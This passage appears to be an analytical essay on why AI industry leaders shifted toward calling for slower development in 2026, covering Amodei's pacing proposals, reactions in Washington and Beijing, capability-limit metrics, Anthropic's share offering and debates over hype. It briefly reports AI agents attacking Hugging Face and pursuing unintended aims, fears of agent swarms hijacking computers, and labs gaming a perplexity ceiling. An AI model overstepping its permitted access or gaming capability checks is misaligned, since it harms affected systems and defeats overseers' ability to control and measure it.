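The two statements are easy to confuse, but Coxon described what other people believed, and "could" covers a chance of one in a thousand as well as one in three. Hubinger gave a number, but for ten years rather than the four left in the decade. Neither gave a new argument or new data. Hubinger's figure wasn't unusual. Almost half of the researchers who answered Grace's 2022 survey had given at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, though without a deadline, and Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance of things going very badly. Nobody can check such figures against past cases, so Hinton's agreement added his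 authority to the estimate but didn't make it more precise.

Philip Ball, a British science writer, thinks the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation should set off a political scramble when famous people had said the same things for years. He suggests that the resignation may have been the last straw for a public already uneasy about AI. It also helped that congressional elections were eight weeks away. Members of Congress were pressing Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, to keep it in session so that they could act, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

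### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay of about 3,800 words, at 10 a.m. Eastern time that Saturday (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He began with the hopes he had set out two years earlier, such as curing most major diseases within five to ten years, which he still held. In terms of Morris's framework, he had changed his mind about trajectory, meaning how fast AI was moving, much more than about whether it would be good or bad.

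Amodei gave two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together with a devotion that he said would have been catastrophic in more capable systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers on a huge scale. By September 2027, readers can judge whether laboratories had such systems, although a successful slowdown would make it harder to tell whether he had been right.

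He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act on their own or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra months. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, researchers can now see what goes wrong by studying current models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Yudkowsky and others would reply that a more capable system may fail in ways that researchers cannot observe in today's models.

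"Pacing", Amodei wrote, did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
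3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. For the third, Amodei listed possible agreements from easiest to hardest, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing on testing models before release would be harder, and setting a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side able to deter the other.

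An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk quoted it and added, "Dario is right." Musk had signed the pause letter of 2023, but Berkowitz presents his agreement as a shock, saying he had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), a software developer's blog post from the same day, reproduces Altman's message, which included a promise to admit evaluators on the same terms.

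| Person | What he said | What he committed his company to | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Companies must slow the pace of improvement | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | How much slower, and whether Anthropic would slow down alone |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | Nothing | Which of the proposals he meant |
| Altman | "We need to pace the frontier" | The same kind of evaluators | How much slower, and who would decide |
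| Hassabis | "The direction is correct" | Nothing | The details, which he said "need working through" |

Two of the four men promised to let inspectors in, but none specified a speed, a starting date or an event that would make his company stop. Altman later said that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety checks and monitoring take time. By that definition, a company is pacing itself whenever its safety work delays a model. Altman also said that OpenAI need not wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

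Huamani (2026) collected other executives' views in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of evaluators, but did not want a handful of companies to control the process. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, saying that each laboratory was already responsible for training its models safely and would face heavy liability if it failed. Huang said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

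Zuckerberg's argument works for ordinary accidents, where a company expects to pay for the harm it does. It is weaker for the disasters Amodei had in mind, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump answered on Sunday from his golf course in Ireland. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen", and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On Monday the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative website, published *Hey Dario* (2026), which began by calling Amodei the most annoying chief executive in the country.

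David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic on Saturday night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by powerful companies to obtain rules that suit them. This was a fair test up to a point, because a company that believes its own warnings should be willing to give something up. But a company may also sincerely believe that slowing down alone would let a less careful rival take the lead, and so ask for a rule that binds everyone.

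Others objected to who was asking for limits. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei wanted to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine and agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and argued that the industry should not police itself. This criticism bears on who should write the rules, but it does not show that the danger is exaggerated.

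The response in China was hostile for a different reason. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, remarks that the ministry treated an executive's blog post as White House policy.

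The state-run *Global Times* quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation but was openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research in Shenzhen, thought that describing AI as decisive for national security turned an AI company into "strategic infrastructure".

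Xiang identified a real conflict in the plan. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Chip controls protect that lead and so give democracies room to slow down. To a Chinese official, accepting a slowdown under those controls would mean staying in second place permanently. The comparison with missile treaties doesn't remove the problem, since those treaties worked between two countries that could already destroy each other. Cooperation on narrower matters was still possible, and during a Chinese state visit that month the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

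On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The warnings continued, and officials grew impatient. On 24 October Axios ran a story headlined "Washington's message to AI execs: Please shut up".

### Two proposals on one day

In late November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. On 30 November, four years after the release of ChatGPT, the leaders of both companies published proposals. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes these proposals and reports that Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep people in control of AI.

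Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined an American law based on the September plan. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block the training or release of a model. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

The waiting period would restrain an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described by limiting how often models can build their successors. If every model has to wait 90 days before it helps with its successor, a chain in which each model builds the next can have only about four links a year, however clever the models become. With a 60-day wait, it can have about six. The rule would slow the feedback that worries Amodei most, but it would not limit how large each improvement is, and a company could keep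 working with its older models during the wait.

Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable. He wanted the law to set a minimum that individual states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. These positions count against the simplest version of the charge of regulatory capture, because established companies usually lobby for one national rule and protection from liability.

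Sacks made a better version of the charge in reply. Audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but a small firm may not. Sacks thought the scheme could not work for the many small custom models that businesses were adopting. Whether this is right depends on which companies and models the law would cover. Rules that applied only to the few companies with the most capable models would cost small firms nothing, but they would miss small models that people can download and strip of safeguards.

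Mowshowitz criticised Amodei from the other direction. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards by setting a good example, a strategy he calls a "race to the top", and that its example has most force when it is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that the example also draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", and so sees little benefit in other companies copying them. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy.

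Altman and Brockman went further than Amodei in one respect. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. They wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be "beyond our control" if it was vastly beyond our understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Altman had rejected the word "deceleration" in July, but he was now proposing limits, although laboratories could raise them.

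### How to measure a limit

A ceiling needs a measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability, *p*, that it assigned to each word that actually came next. For a passage of *n* words:

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the reciprocal of that, 4, is the perplexity. On average the model was as unsure as a person choosing between four equally likely words. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because testers can score any model on the same passage, and because people can guess the same words, which would give a human score for comparison.

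On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

The first and last objections are related. After pretraining, laboratories use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting the next word. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore stop improving its pretraining and keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. It might also be able to game the measure simply by training a model to predict ordinary prose slightly worse than it could.

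Kaplan works for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, but any laboratory can check the argument on its own models without having to trust Anthropic. Kaplan also weakened the case for an obvious alternative, a cap on the computing power used for training. Better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so capability could keep rising under a fixed cap. Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because it requires only a calendar to measure, although someone still has to decide which models count as new.

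### What the companies did

By the time Amodei published his second essay, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators and had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft, and that no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment.

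Six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said in September would greatly reduce the risk. If METR's estimate is right, a company working at twice its earlier pace could stop completely for six weeks and return to its old trend six weeks after restarting. Amodei considered the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic gave up between a ninth and a quarter of its lead over China, assuming that Chinese companies did not slow down too.

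Anthropic's new waiting period is also much shorter than the one it wants Congress to impose. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Under that rule, Anthropic could build 26 models a year, each helping to improve the next. The gap fits Amodei's position that no company can go much slower than its rivals without a law.

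OpenAI's clearest sacrifices were releasing Astra more slowly and postponing its share offering, which Altman justified by the amount of safety work still to do. The company had promised in September to admit evaluators on Anthropic's terms. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had really delayed anything. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the relevant passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another argued that a sham would not have required moving staff, as Anthropic had done. A third thought an employee would expose such a public claim if it were false. An evaluator with an employee's access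 could settle the matter by comparing Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision with what its computers were doing in December.

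## What moves elite opinion: the explanations compared

Whether Anthropic gave up anything real by waiting six weeks is part of a wider argument about why people like Dario Amodei change what they say in public. Six explanations are common: new evidence, competition for money, the wish to forestall legislation, media attention, changes of political coalition, and tight networks of insiders. Several can apply at once, but each predicts something that the others don't, and the histories of recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and AI provide a rough test.

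| Explanation | What it predicts | Where it fits best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Opinion moves after a finding, even among people who would rather it didn't | AI timelines after GPT-4 | The end of the grey goo scare, 2004 |
| Competition for money | People promise most when they need funds, and disown fears that put funds at risk | Nanotechnology, 2000 to 2004 | The biologists' pause, 1974 |
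| Forestalling legislation | Voluntary rules appear when a law seems likely | Recombinant DNA, 1975 to 1977 | Amodei's request for a binding law, 2026 |
| Media attention | The mood follows coverage, and the most dramatic version wins | The claim about 47% of jobs, 2014 | Newspapers' sober coverage of AI, 2021 to 2022 |
| Political coalition | The mood changes when power changes hands | From Bletchley to Paris, 2023 to 2025 | September 2026 |
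| Insider networks | People who know each other change their minds together | The laboratory heads, September 2026 | Drexler's circle after 2004 |

Three famous cases can't establish a general law, but they are enough to show where an explanation breaks down.

### What the evidence moved

Opinion about how fast AI will advance has followed the evidence fairly closely. Between Katja Grace's surveys of 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. According to the column *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026), some prominent insiders ended 2025 sceptical about AI's prospects, and chief executives were openly discussing a bubble. Then updates made several major models much better at writing software, and within weeks, at the start of 2026, the industry was enthusiastic again.

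Opinion about whether AI will turn out well has barely responded to findings about capability. The median researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in all three of Grace's surveys, and Amodei's own estimates hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Findings about capability can therefore explain why powerful people expect transformative AI sooner, but not why the same people talk mostly about abundance one year and extinction the next. Explaining that shift would take evidence about whether AI can be controlled, which is much scarcer. The best example is the break-in at Hugging Face.

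New evidence explains only some of the older shifts in opinion too. Herbert Boyer's enzyme gave biologists a good reason for alarm in 1973, but new data did not prompt James Watson's reversal or the retreat from grey goo.

### Money and the threat of a law

Competition for money best explains how elite opinion on nanotechnology changed. Scientists adopted the word while it attracted funds, and disowned Drexler's machines once the machines began to frighten the people who voted on budgets. In AI, investment and expectations increase each other. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, says that the trillions invested in the technology create a situation that "both requires this kind of hype and causes it". A company raises money on a large promise, spends it on computers, and then needs a larger promise to pay for more.

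Self-interest can account for almost anything a scientist says, so it doesn't explain why they say one thing rather than another. A scientist who promises wonders can be said to be attracting money, one who warns of disaster to be advertising the power of the work, and one who reassures the public to be protecting a grant. To be testable, the explanation has to specify who should say what, and when. One reasonable version is that people disown a fear that threatens their own funding and spread a fear that threatens a rival's. Richard Smalley, who directed a nanoscale research centre while attacking Drexler, fits this version well, although he had doubts before the scare began. The biologists of 1974 do not fit it, because they stopped experiments of their own that they wanted to do.

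The wish to prevent legislation can also lead people to behave in opposite ways, but in a predictable order. Before politicians pay attention, strict voluntary rules help keep them from stepping in. Once bills have been introduced, arguing that the danger was exaggerated works better. American biologists adopted such rules in 1975 and made that argument in 1977, when Congress had sixteen bills before it.

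AI executives have only partly followed this pattern of trying to avoid legislation. The laboratories' voluntary accord of September 2026 fits it, but Sam Altman's request for licences in 2023 and Amodei's request for a binding law in 2026 are hard to explain as attempts to avoid legislation. Regulatory capture doesn't explain Amodei's proposal well either, because he turned down protection from state rules and lawsuits.

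### Elections and friendships

Changes of government account for much of the contrast between the Bletchley and Paris summits. They explain little about nanotechnology, since federal spending kept rising after George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton. They also explain little about September 2026, when Donald Trump had already been in office for twenty months and dismissed the warnings.

By then the opposition was divided. Senator Bernie Sanders had issued a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. LPE Project, a left-wing site on law and economics, points out that the number came from ChatGPT, and that Sanders's fears have since grown to include a literal apocalypse. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that most of the left has decided to hate, mock and ignore AI. In September the socialist magazine Jacobin published opposing views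 of extinction risk. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) treats the existential risks as real and sees the industry's concentrated power as the obstacle to managing them. A week later, Richard Seymour called talk of extinction a sales pitch. Both men were hostile to the companies but disagreed about the risk, which suggests that political loyalties influence which existing beliefs people adopt more than they create new ones.

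According to the network explanation, elite opinion moves through personal connections. Paul Berg postponed his tumour-virus experiment after a colleague telephoned him, and later chose who attended the Asilomar conference. In AI, four laboratory heads endorsed a slowdown within nine hours. The political scientist David Karpf develops the idea most fully in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). He argues that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to thinking more clearly, and that members' careers, fortunes and romantic lives depend on the community. In his view, they have talked each other into the same extreme conclusions.

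Karpf's explanation fits some of the people involved. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found that community, and many lab employees come from it. But Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell made their careers in universities, and many of the conference authors in Grace's surveys shared some of the worry. Karpf also claims that members naturally don't want governments to regulate the industry, but in July more than a thousand lab employees had asked the American government to help build the means of slowing AI down.

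Closeness alone doesn't bring influence, either. Drexler's supporters were a tight group with firm beliefs, but after 2004 few people with money or office listened to them. Networks also don't explain the timing of a swing. Yudkowsky, the investor Peter Thiel and the founders of DeepMind were meeting around 2010, more than a decade before governments took an interest. Evidence also travels through networks. The heads of the laboratories see unreleased models before anyone else does, so an outsider can't tell whether they agree because they copied one another or because they saw similar test results.

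### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Critics accused the industry of using doom as marketing in 2023, and the blog post *Selling You The End Of The World* repeated the charge in June 2026, when Anthropic called for a way to pause development. Seymour's essay, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls this "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes a milder version of the case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). Together their argument looks like this:

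1. Anyone who warns that AI could end humanity is also telling people that AI is, or soon will be, enormously powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay for power.
3. The danger gives careful people a reason to build the technology before careless people do.
4. Warnings therefore bring AI companies money and help them grow.
5. The warnings have no good basis, so the money rests on an illusion.

It is hard to dispute that a warning advertises AI's power, whatever the speaker intends. The claim that it also attracts customers is weaker. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," Serazio jokes, but the ability to do harm doesn't imply usefulness. Nerve gas, for example, can kill a city but is no help with office work. Serazio's own research also gives reason to doubt the claim. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency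 and entrepreneurial empowerment, with products that organise book clubs and help children write fan letters. When the companies pay for advertising, they sell convenience. Talk of extinction could still impress investors, because they are buying a share of whatever AI becomes.

Seymour has good grounds for saying that the danger of AI has served as a reason to build it. OpenAI's founders gave this reason in 2015. The same reasoning explains how someone can sincerely fear a technology and still work on it.

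The most ambitious part of his essay is the argument that the fear has no basis. He says Nick Bostrom's theory depends on a confusion about the word "goal". A language model is a fixed mathematical function that runs when someone uses it. Engineers may find it convenient to say the model wants something, as people say a thermostat wants the room to be warm, but the "goal" is only a regularity in its output. Bostrom, he argues, then treats this regularity as a real cause that can generate further goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

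This is a fair warning against careless language, but it doesn't remove the danger. A thermostat has no desires, yet a faulty one can overheat a room. Safety depends on whether a system reliably behaves as though it were pursuing something its makers didn't intend. OpenAI's agents did so at Hugging Face, whether or not they wanted anything. Seymour's objection does have force against the most detailed stories of machines that plot for years, because those require a pattern of behavior to persist and grow in ways that nobody has observed.

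Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a researcher in Barcelona, asks in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) why the excitement has lasted so long when hype usually ends in disappointment. He defines "deep hype" as long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, set in a future too distant and undefined for anyone to check now. A narrow promise, such as insulin, is easy to test and hard to rescue if it fails. A machine that is supposed to do everything may fail at one thing after another while its backers rename the goal and keep raising money. This suits venture capital, which funds firms that may not make a profit for years and needs a story about why they will be worth a fortune. He adds that investors can present their bets as a moral duty when the company claims to be protecting humanity's future.

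Deep hype describes well the decades when I. J. Good and his successors could always move their predicted dates. It fits recent years less well, because *AI 2027* and Amodei's September 2026 warning both gave dates that others could check. Belsunces Gonçalves also thinks that deep hype presents regulation as obsolete. Marc Andreessen's manifesto does this, but a chief executive who asks Congress to let the government block his models does not.

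The usual reply to these arguments is that the insiders believe what they say. Karpf, who dislikes the industry, insists that they do, but adds, "just because *they* believe *it* doesn't mean *we* should believe *them*." The reply rebuts the claim that the warnings are a cynical trick, but not the arguments of Seymour and Serazio, who both accept that people like Jacob Coxon may be sincere and argue only that the warnings help the companies anyway.

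A better reply is that some people gave something up to issue their warnings, which someone making a sales pitch doesn't normally do. Hinton left Google, and Berg's committee gave up experiments. Coxon resigned from a very well-paid job at Anthropic, though Karpf expects him to have another one in AI safety soon. These sacrifices are evidence that people mean what they say, but not that they are right. They are also little evidence about the sincerity of colleagues who issue the same warning and keep their shares.

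Some of the industry's opponents object to answering every claim about AI by calling it hype. The essay *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* accepts that there is plenty of hype but calls this response dangerously inadequate. For example, a system can be oversold and still put people out of work.

### Two companies and one stock market

In autumn 2026, two companies provided partial evidence on whether warnings bring in money or cost money. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said on 11 September that the company would not go public that year. He told Fortune that, given what was happening with safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). If safety was the real reason, OpenAI put off an offering that might have valued it at $1 trillion.

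But Ma also notes that the *New York Times* reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. One of its main considerations then was SpaceX, whose shares had jumped after a record sale and quickly fallen. Investors were nervous about war with Iran and the price of oil. This was before the break-in at Hugging Face, so safety concerns may have strengthened the decision but probably didn't prompt it. The postponement is therefore weak evidence of a costly warning.

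The stall in OpenAI's revenue came too late to support a purely commercial explanation of the decision. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. But revenue had grown by 50% between the second quarter and the third, so sales were still climbing when Altman spoke in September.

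Anthropic made the opposite choice while warning at least as strongly. In its filing of 26 October, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

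These figures are less dramatic than they look, because the second-longest section that Mills lists, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that isn't seen as an existential threat. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) notes that securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. Amodei had already written about catastrophic risks in his essays, so leaving them out would have invited lawsuits. Much of the filing also describes how an accident could hurt the business through new regulation or a damaged reputation, which an advertisement would be unlikely to do.

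Investors bought the shares eagerly despite the warnings. Anthropic priced them at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and sold 980 million instead of 825 million, as Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. It raised $81 billion, the most of any first share sale and about a quarter more than the original number of shares would have brought at the top of the range. The price rose 17% on the first day. Although it briefly fell below $83, by 4 December it was about 45% higher, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

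Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic helps show whether the warnings attracted investors. Altman and Amodei called for slower development on the same day, in similar words. If such warnings sold shares, they should have helped both companies, yet Landymore reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. The obvious differences between the companies are commercial. Anthropic dominates sales to businesses, while OpenAI lost more on its operations in one quarter than Anthropic had in its whole history. The doubts investors expressed to Krudy were also ordinary ones, about price, the size of the market and protection from competitors.

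A defender of the criti-hype argument could answer that Anthropic has the stronger reputation for worrying, and that some customers trust it for that reason. A comparison of two companies can't rule this out. It does show that a warning is not enough to bring in money, and that a record share sale after a warning is poor evidence that the warning caused it. It also doesn't support the claim that warnings hurt the companies that give them. The clearest candidate for such harm is Anthropic's delay in pretraining, but its shares were still far above the offer price four days after Amodei described the delay on 30 November.

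### The competition for attention

Marc Audétat, a Swiss scholar of science and technology, focuses on who notices expectations rather than who pays for them. The supply of films, books, articles and videos keeps growing while people's time does not, so everything published competes for a fixed amount of attention. Scientific promises compete for it too, because funders find popular promises harder to refuse. Audétat thinks research now operates under a "regime of promising", which depends on competitive grants, researchers who apply for them and media demand for breakthroughs. The regime could collapse if one of these disappeared or if people stopped trusting the promises.

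His best evidence comes from a 1993 study by the sociologist Ulrike Felt, who compared newspaper coverage of high-temperature superconductors in four countries. These materials carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier ones, and scientists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich made a key discovery in 1986. The Swiss, German and Austrian papers concentrated on technical details, while the American papers promoted technological dreams and a race with Japan. Felt connected this with American universities' dependence on public support and with physicists' ability to use press coverage when they bargained for funds. The science was the same in all four countries, so it can't explain the difference in tone.

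Audétat uses the same idea to explain why predictions about AI turned dark. Around 2000, promoters promised to cure cancer and slow ageing, and after some years these futures were "too bright to be credible". Predictions of disruption were more believable and more exciting, so they spread. His account fits both the claim that machines would take 47% of jobs and Coxon's resignation. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Two other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Fortune (2026) compared the three posts and concluded that the argument hadn't obviously changed, but its reach and the political setting had.

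Attention, though, explains when executives spoke better than it explains what they believed. Laboratory employees had published their letter in July and OpenAI had slowed the release of Astra in August, weeks before Coxon was widely known. His post made it harder for executives to stay silent and may have determined which week they spoke.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether dark stories about AI fill the leading newspapers, as they should if such stories always won out over hopeful ones. It covered 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Each had AI as a main subject and mentioned it in the title or first paragraph. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs dominated, who was quoted, and whether the language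 was grandiose or disappointed. Their agreement was high, generally above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Newspaper | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| All three | 208 | 46% | 37% |

The overall lean towards benefits comes entirely from the *Journal*. In the other two papers combined, costs dominated 46% of the articles and benefits 34%. Most articles used neither grandiose nor disappointed language, but disappointed language was more common than grandiose language. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. Nine in ten dealt mainly with the present. Vicsek and colleagues conclude that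 AI was not in a phase of hype, which by their definition requires both extravagant language and rising coverage.

This is a useful correction to the habit of blaming the press for every swing. But the study period ended five months before ChatGPT appeared, when coverage had dipped from a peak in 2019, so the study doesn't show how the same papers covered AI in 2023 or 2026. The coverage rarely mentioned job losses, which supports Audétat's claim that the panic about them had passed. The study does count against any suggestion that newspapers steadily generate alarm by themselves.

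In its sample, benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Part of this gap may come from the subject, because a reporter covering a product launch naturally calls the maker. Even so, it suggests that newspapers often reflect the mood of the people they interview. If that was still true in 2026, coverage would have changed when laboratory heads changed their tone, and the press would have seemed from outside to lead the way.

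### Who is certain, and of what?

At first sight, AI contradicts MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the makers of a technology doubt it more than its committed backers do. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed its staff and the American public, and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed about how fast it would progress.

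The public is doubtful, as the theory predicts for outsiders. The employees look far more confident than the theory predicts for producers, but the survey isn't a clean test because a company's staff includes salespeople and lawyers as well as the engineers who run the tests. In MacKenzie's terms, a salesperson is a committed believer who doesn't make the product. The survey also has no separate group of investors or officials, who should be the most certain of all under the theory.

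The Forecasting Research Institute polled a more varied panel in April and May 2026, asking when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. Among those assuming this would happen this century, the median expert answered 2050. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding forecasting record but not necessarily any knowledge of AI, answered 2047. The experts were slightly more cautious, consistent with the trough, but three years is a trivial gap on a question like this. The answers also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 91%, because one remarkable discovery is a much lower bar than outperforming most professionals in all those occupations, and the panel answered before the events of the summer.

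The theory fits AI better if certainty about the technology's power is separated from certainty about its safety. MacKenzie studied doubts about whether missiles were accurate, and the equivalent doubt in AI is whether the system will do what its makers want. The people near the work do seem to doubt this most, judging by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and the employees who reportedly thought their own strongest models unsafe to release. Trump, who backs the technology but doesn't build it, dismissed the dangers. This pattern is based on what a few people have said, and nobody has yet surveyed engineers, investors and officials with the same questions.

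### How much was a correction?

A swing in opinion can look like fashion when people are correcting an earlier mistake. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), Philip Ball argues that nobody should give insiders' views extra weight, because most of their predictions have been wrong and working in the industry makes them less reliable. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and published the result under the title *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

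Todd found that the public and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

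So for this period Ball is wrong about who was less reliable. His complaint applies much better to the field's early leaders, such as Herbert Simon. The score also shows a small certainty trough, since company leaders, who have to persuade investors, were slightly too optimistic and experts were slightly not optimistic enough.

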